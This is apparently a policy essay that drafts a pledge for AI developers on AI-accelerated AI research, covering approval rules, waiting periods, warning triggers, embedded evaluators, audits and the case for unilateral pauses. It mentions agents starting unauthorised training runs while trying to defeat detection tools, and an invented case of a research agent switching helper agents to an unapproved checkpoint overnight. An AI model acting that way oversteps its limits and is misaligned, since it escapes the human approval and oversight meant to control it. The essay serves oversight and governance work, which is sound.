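No developer's framework contains a refusal that an outsider can enforce, so a drafter has to write one, and can take some parts from two proposals from spring 2025. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025) describes warning signs at which a developer should pause unless it already has strong protections. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a two-day workshop with 20 participants, lists four safeguards. Developers would need two before agents automate most of their research, and the other two before agents can dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Clymer and colleagues also observed that the Beijing red line requires human approval but that nobody had settled what makes approval meaningful.

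The main additions since then are waiting periods before a new model may help build the next one, and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access similar to its staff's.

### The refused act

A company could pledge not to pursue a whole research programme, not to use new models early, or not to hand certain decisions over to AI. Ruling out the programme sends the clearest signal, but the company would then have to decide which of its everyday coding tools count as part of it. In a passage Häggström quotes, Amodei objects that people treat recursive self-improvement as all or nothing when it is "a broad spectrum of activities". He would draw the line with the 60-to-90-day wait he wants written into law, which a qualified agency could lengthen.

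A waiting period applies however AI helped to build the model, so renaming the work doesn't avoid it. But it leaves open who decides what happens when the wait ends. A rule about decisions settles that, though a company in a hurry could approve a new model every day. It makes sense to use both, with illustrative numbers:

> Article 1. No AI system may decide to start a training run of more than 200 GPU-hours or to put a successor model to work. A named employee must make each of these decisions in writing, after seeing the proposal or the test results. An approval lapses if anyone changes the run's code, rewards, data rules or permitted settings. No successor may work on AI development until 14 days after its final tests. "Successor" includes any version saved during training and any substantially rewritten scaffold.

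The 14 days match Anthropic's voluntary wait, but they start after the final tests because an approver can't do much before there are results to read.

### The permitted tools

It is simpler to permit everything that the pledge doesn't restrict, which also leaves unrelated work such as accounting unrestricted. A list of approved products would be easy for staff to follow, but it couldn't separate permitted uses from restricted ones, because the same coding agent can correct a typo or design a training method. Some permitted work still needs conditions, because agents can change what a successor model learns long before anyone has to approve that model.

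> Article 2. The company may use AI for anything else, on two conditions. First, an employee reviews every change to the code, data and instructions that determine what a successor learns, before the company uses it. Second, research agents stop for an employee's review after 24 hours, 120 agent-hours or 200 GPU-hours, whichever comes first. Neither condition applies to an automated search with a fixed score and a written list of permitted settings.

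The last sentence is a short form of the AutoML exemption, and a full pledge would use the longer wording.

### The early-warning triggers

Articles 1 and 2 apply from the day the company signs, so triggers only need to tighten them. A trigger can be based on how fast AI is improving, what agents can do, or how much the company depends on agents.

Davidson sets the danger threshold at AI that could triple the pace of software progress, meaning improvement from better algorithms, data and scaffolds rather than more chips. A developer that used to halve the compute it needed for a given result once a year would now halve it three times a year, and so need one-eighth as much after a year. The warning sign comes earlier, when a developer makes three years' worth of progress in 18 months and AI is plausibly the cause. Davidson wants developers to check their pace every two months against their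 pace in 2020 to 2023.

The long window guards against a lucky run of discoveries, but if the pace doubled overnight, developers would have to wait a year and a half to see three years' progress. Davidson therefore accepts one year's progress in six months when AI is very likely to be responsible.

These are multiples of software progress, which is only part of overall progress. In a simple model where algorithms and training compute contribute equally, doubling software progress raises the overall pace to 1.5 times its earlier rate, and tripling it raises the pace to 2 times. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was about 2 times. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it had raised software progress to roughly 2.6 times the earlier rate. This comparison is rough because the baselines differ, but it puts Anthropic well past Davidson's warning sign and not far from the level he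 considers extremely dangerous.

A sudden jump could carry a company past both levels before anyone had measured the pace. To guard against this, Davidson suggests testing new models on perhaps ten research tasks. The developer might argue that a model that can't complete five of them on its own won't speed up progress much. The test is adequate if it's hard to believe that a model could fail it and still triple the pace, even if it doesn't measure the acceleration. Developers would write a harder version whenever models came close to passing. Agents' performance varies so much across types of research that the choice of tasks would matter more than the exact passing threshold.

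Clymer and colleagues define automation by how much a company depends on its agents. They count most research as automated once losing the agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half the company's engineers and researchers. No company will run that experiment, but a labour uplift of about 2 would roughly meet the definition, because staff who work twice as fast with agents would produce half as much without them. Kwa estimated an uplift of 2.5 for Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026. If that estimate is right, the deadline for the first two safeguards had already passed.

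Their other threshold is more alarming and much harder to observe. Agents would cross it if they could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training. Clymer and colleagues propose no metric for this, and they describe both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". A pledge shouldn't use either threshold as a trigger, but it can include their safeguards, such as quickly telling the home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that AI-accelerated research creates.

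> Article 3. Each quarter, the evaluators estimate how fast the company's best models, including internal ones, have improved over the past six months. They also test its strongest agent on ten research tasks they keep secret. A warning is in force if the rate of improvement exceeds 1.5 times the company's rate in a fixed period before AI gave significant help, or if the agent completes five tasks alone.

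### The evidence and the judge

A signed statement from the chief executive takes the least effort to produce, but it is also the easiest kind of evidence to get wrong. A company report contains more information, but the company's staff choose what to include. Raw records are tedious to read, but they are the only kind of evidence that can show that the company's claims are false.

Records alone won't show whether anyone understood what they signed. Clymer and colleagues want developers to understand thoroughly how their systems are trained, tested and shown to be safe, and not to let AI systems assess the safety evidence unless there is a compelling reason to trust those systems. An approver who has read only a model's summary of another model's tests doesn't meet that standard.

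> Article 4. For every training job, the company records the chips it used, the person or agent that ordered it, the weights it started from, the weights it produced and the approval. Approvers explain in their own words what changed and why the evidence is good enough. A job without a record counts as unapproved.

The judge could be a committee of the board, a government agency or an outside evaluator. Board members already have access and legal duties, but many of those duties are to shareholders. A government could set up an agency with legal powers that no contract provides. Outside evaluators exist now, so a company can appoint them this year and hand the job to an agency later. Davidson wants a third party to sign off on high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly, through a process the public can follow. One of his reasons is that rivals may take fewer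 risks if they can see that someone responsible is checking.

> Article 5. Two outside evaluators, appointed for two years, decide what this pledge means, whether the company has broken it and whether a warning is in force. The company may not dismiss them or reduce their access during that time. If they disagree, the stricter finding holds until a third evaluator decides.

### The response and the rule for amendment

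A pause of fixed length is easy to check but may end before anyone has solved the problem. A pause that lasts until the problem is solved is harder to check, because someone has to judge when that has happened. Anthropic combined the two in its six-week delay to pre-training, which it will extend if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January, Reuters reported.

Davidson's pause ends when the developer has protections in place, including security that could withstand a well-resourced state and enough monitoring to stop a misaligned AI from corrupting its successors. A company that suspects a false alarm could give a few employees the new model and measure in a controlled trial how much faster they work. If it then went ahead, it would revisit the decision monthly for six months.

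A fast-moving developer might already be under a warning when it signs the pledge, so an automatic halt would probably discourage it from signing. Longer waits are a milder first step.

> Article 6. After a breach, the company stops the run or withdraws the model within 24 hours and publishes an account of the breach within 30 days. While a warning is in force, the 14-day wait becomes 60 days and the limits on research agents halve.

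The rules for amending the pledge need as much care as the refusal. Davidson would let a developer exceed its speed limit by writing a new policy with a higher one, so the limit is only as strong as the procedure for rewriting it. An unchangeable text would have prevented Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause, but it would also preserve every drafting mistake. Making the pledge easy to tighten and hard to loosen would make such a withdrawal harder while still letting the company correct mistakes.

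> Article 7. The company may tighten this pledge at any time. It may loosen the pledge only with both evaluators' consent and six months' public notice, which must show the old and new wording side by side. The old wording applies to any run that has already started.

### Six invented cases

In a settings search, a program tunes six listed training settings with five permitted values each (15,625 combinations). It tries 400 combinations at 0.4 GPU-hours each, or 160 GPU-hours in total, and keeps the one that does best on a score employees fixed beforehand. The search is exempt, and nobody needs to look at the individual trials. When the company uses the winning settings for a run of several million GPU-hours, Article 1 requires approval for that run.

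**A faster chip routine.** An engineer asks a model for a faster version of one routine in the training program. The new version cuts training time by 1%, or 50,000 GPU-hours on a run of 5 million. Article 2 permits this once an employee has reviewed the code. Dozens of such routines would add up, and the pace estimate is meant to measure their combined effect.

But suppose the run is half finished. Changing its code would cancel the approval, so the company would have to approve the whole run again for the sake of a 1% gain that affects nothing the model learns. Article 1 is too strict here and needs another sentence:

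> A reviewed change does not end an approval if the old and new code give the same results, within a tolerance that employees set before the run.

The tolerance is necessary because a faster routine may add numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently.

Suppose fifty agents start experiments at 6 p.m. and nobody will review their work until 8 a.m. They would work for 700 agent-hours but use only 180 GPU-hours, so a limit on computing alone would not stop them. Under Article 2 they must stop at 8.24 p.m., when they reach 120 agent-hours. If they carry on until morning, the company has broken its pledge. It could instead run eight agents all night, which comes to 112 agent-hours, or pay someone to review the work in the evening. A drafter who finds this limit too strict could raise it, because Article 1 still prevents the agents from putting anything they build to use.

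**A model that writes its own training problems.** A model writes two million programming problems, a program checks the answers, and the model trains on them for 3,000 GPU-hours. An employee approves the run and will later decide whether to use the result. This ought to be permitted, but Article 2 requires an employee to review every change to the data. At a minute per problem, that would take one person nearly 17 years. A more sensible rule is:

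> For data that an AI system generates, the employee reviews the generating method, the checking program and a random sample.

If 1% of the problems share a fault, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of missing them all. If only 0.1% do, the chance rises to 74%, so the approver still needs good tests of the finished model.

Suppose a research agent notices at 2 a.m. that the latest checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training) from an approved run scores four points higher than the model its twelve helper agents use. It switches them to the new checkpoint, and by 9 a.m. they have made 340 changes to the company's code. This breaches the pledge because an AI system put a successor into use, even though the run was approved and the new version may well be better. The company has 24 hours to withdraw the checkpoint. It also needs to trace the 340 changes, since the unapproved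 model wrote them.

Suppose a company finishes a successor model every 120 days, including the 14-day wait. Its models improve at twice the baseline rate, and the right person has signed every approval. The company hasn't broken the pledge, but a warning is in force, so the wait rises to 60 days and the full cycle to 166 days.

If no other work happened during the extra 46 days, the pace would fall from 2 to about 1.45. That is just below the trigger, so the pace warning would lapse. The wait would shrink to 14 days again, the pace would climb back to 2, and the warning would return. In practice, older models would keep working during the wait and the pace would fall by less. Either way, nothing in Article 6 checks whether the person signing still understands what the company is building. It should say:

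> A warning stays in force until both evaluators lift it. During a warning, the company may not start training a new successor until its employees have explained to the evaluators, without AI help, how they trained and tested the latest one and why it behaves differently from the one before it.

This makes the first safeguard from Clymer and colleagues a condition. A company that met it could continue at twice its old pace. A drafter who worries about the speed itself, as well as the loss of understanding, should also cap the pace.

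### What an auditor would inspect

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. A well-written pledge is already a set of such claims. For example, evaluators could falsify "No successor started work before an employee approved it" by finding a single log of a successor working before it was approved.

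An auditor can start with the run records, checking start times against approvals and looking for approvals that someone wrote afterwards. The auditor can also trace each model back through the weights it started from. Each step back should lead to another recorded job.

The auditor can use compute accounts to check whether the run records are complete. A company with 50,000 chips has 36 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month. If its run records cover 99% of them, the missing 1% is 360,000 GPU-hours, enough for 1,800 runs at the 200-GPU-hour limit. A gap of that size could hide a successor model. Idle or broken chips will account for much of any gap, so the auditor needs readings from the machines themselves as well as the scheduler's logs.

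Clymer and colleagues want tools that detect agents misusing compute, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs, even if the agents try to defeat the tools. An agent could therefore break a company's pledge without the company knowing. Articles 4 and 5 still treat this as a breach, because a company that could plead ignorance would have a reason not to monitor its agents.

Interviews provide information missing from the logs, such as when engineers began using a new model informally. The auditor should choose employees at random and interview them without their managers present. Approvers should explain a few of their past decisions, and staff should be able to name a run they thought should not have been approved.

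All this requires much more than a login to the finished model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

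More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September that sets out what embedded evaluators need. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions, and each has a use in auditing a pledge:

| Condition in the letter | What it would mean for the pledge |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and keep editorial control | Neither evaluator has other significant business with the company, and their pay doesn't depend on the verdict |
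| Companies embed several organisations with different expertise | One can check compute accounts while another checks whether approvers understand the models |
| Evaluators can publish, after a time-limited redaction process | The company may remove trade secrets or security details, but not a finding that it broke the pledge |
| Companies can't retaliate | Funding continues after an unwelcome verdict |
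| Access matches that of highly privileged employees | Evaluators can open the scheduler's logs themselves and speak to staff alone |

Current practice still falls short. Companies shared their most capable internal models and private information about the pace of progress for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but they approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. In November, OpenAI began a pilot with Apollo Research. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". The team will examine whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. This is valuable, but it doesn't establish who approved a training run. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and any auditor should ask for the same.

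Four months is also short for a pledge without an end date. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating problems. It suggests that companies start by assessing the monitoring of internal agents, those agents' permissions, and model alignment. A drafter would need to add approvals and compute accounts to that list.

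Independence is harder to guarantee than access. The forum has its own standard for evaluators, AEF-1, but Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that it has serious loopholes. According to Bak-Coleman, its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and its donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator may also go easy on a company in the hope of being invited back. The fixed term in Article 5 weakens that incentive until the second year, when reappointment comes up. A drafter could rule out reappointment and bar evaluators from taking a job with the company for two years after they leave.

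### How a company could evade the pledge

An auditor can catch a company relabelling real work as extended testing by listing every place where the model's output went. The auditor should also ask about test periods that suddenly grow from one week to six.

A company can split one run of 1,900 GPU-hours into ten of 190, each starting from the weights that the last one produced. The weights in the run records reveal the chain. So, sometimes, does the distribution of run sizes. If 40 runs in a quarter used between 180 and 200 GPU-hours and only five used between 200 and 220, people are probably steering around the limit. That isn't proof of bad faith, because engineers also shrink experiments to avoid paperwork. The remedy is to count related runs together:

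> Runs that contribute to the same successor count as one run, and research projects that share results count as one project.

Articles 1 and 2 don't specify whose AI systems or chips they cover, so a company could pay a contractor to run the closed loop, or rent another developer's agents to design its next model. Invoices and cloud bills would show the spending, and the finished model would appear on the company's systems without a matching training job. The pledge can close this gap by covering any model the company uses for AI development, no matter who trained it or where. Each of these models, including free ones that staff download, would then need an approval and a wait. The company often won't be able to find out how another developer trained a model, so its approver should record what the company asked and what it was told.

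A company that quietly amends its pledge leaves the least evidence. In September, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would give outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and its choice of evaluators, but notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling its commitments under a later White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. The pilot may yet be a first step towards full access, but if it isn't, OpenAI will have replaced a promise without announcing the change.

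The evaluators should therefore keep a dated copy of the pledge, and each compliance report should quote the original wording next to a description of what the company did. The evaluators should also see the internal guidance on applying the pledge, because a memo that redefines "final tests" could shorten every wait by a week without changing the public text.

### Would a refusal only help less careful rivals?

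A company that keeps this pledge gives up some speed. If its rivals don't slow down too, the most dangerous systems may come from the developers who take the least care. The writer Scott Alexander argued against stopping alone in his post *Against SURA* (short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) describes the fallback plan that Alexander wants to keep available. Careful companies would build powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they could, spend the lead on safety work, and release the AI just before less careful rivals caught up.

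In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander puts a mutual pause that includes governments first, ahead of racing. His second choice is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment.

The argument depends on how much safer the careful company is, how much a refusal changes who is likely to reach a dangerous level first, and how much the extra time helps. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful company gets there first and 20% if a rival does. If the careful company has a 50% chance of being first, the overall risk is 15%. If a refusal cuts that chance to 20%, the overall risk rises to 18%. But if the slower race also gives everyone time to reduce their risks by a quarter, it falls to 13.5%. Any reduction greater than a sixth would justify the refusal. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The argument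 fails if the careful company is no safer than its rivals.

Vitalik doubts that companies can be trusted with that last judgment. He thinks Alexander's plan is in practice the same as openly seeking to dominate, since both rest on "we are the good guys" and both lead to acceleration. A rival that reasoned the same way would speed up too. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone building something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have an extremely good reason to continue.

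Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander attacks a weak version of the proposal. A company could announce a limited pause on its own terms, move its researchers to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed. It would keep its staff and income, and rivals would have an example to match. Irving also denies that a promise to pause only if others do is simply easier to ask for. To keep such a promise, a company must act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing, which companies rarely do.

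For this reason, a pledge's default matters more than its condition. If the pledge takes effect only when rivals sign, uncertainty about them keeps it from starting. If it takes effect at once and ends when someone shows that a rival is behaving worse, the same uncertainty keeps it in force. Häggström would go further and make the restraint unconditional, because he thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he also writes that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company" to let models build their successors without human intervention and understanding. A company that thinks closed loops are too dangerous for anyone doesn't gain by running one first, so the argument about rivals gives it little reason to reject Article 1's approvals.

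The 14-day waits, however, would total six weeks a year if the company built three successors. Under a warning, the company would spend 60 days of every 166 waiting, and a rival without a pledge could gain a good deal of ground. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's reply on China as saying that there are other ways to restrain the country and that the existing lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. That reply doesn't help a company whose closest competitor is in the same country.

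Davidson's answer is an exception. A developer may break its speed limit if keeping it would mean falling behind "a demonstrably less cautious competitor". He attaches no such exception to security or outside oversight, and a pledge can follow the same pattern:

> Article 8. If both evaluators find that a competitor puts successors to work without human approval, and that the competitor is ahead of the company or less than six months behind it, the company may shorten its waiting periods and raise its limits on research agents for up to six months. It must still require the approvals, keep the records and retain the evaluators.

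The evaluators would need to know what happens inside the rival. Davidson notes that companies can roughly tell how many chips a competitor has, which used to limit how far it could secretly pull ahead, but outsiders can't see improvements in its algorithms. According to Scientific American, Anthropic said in June that a pause would require the leading developers to take part and to have a credible way to show that they had slowed. An evaluator embedded in several companies could report whether each one still requires human approval without revealing how any of them trains its models.
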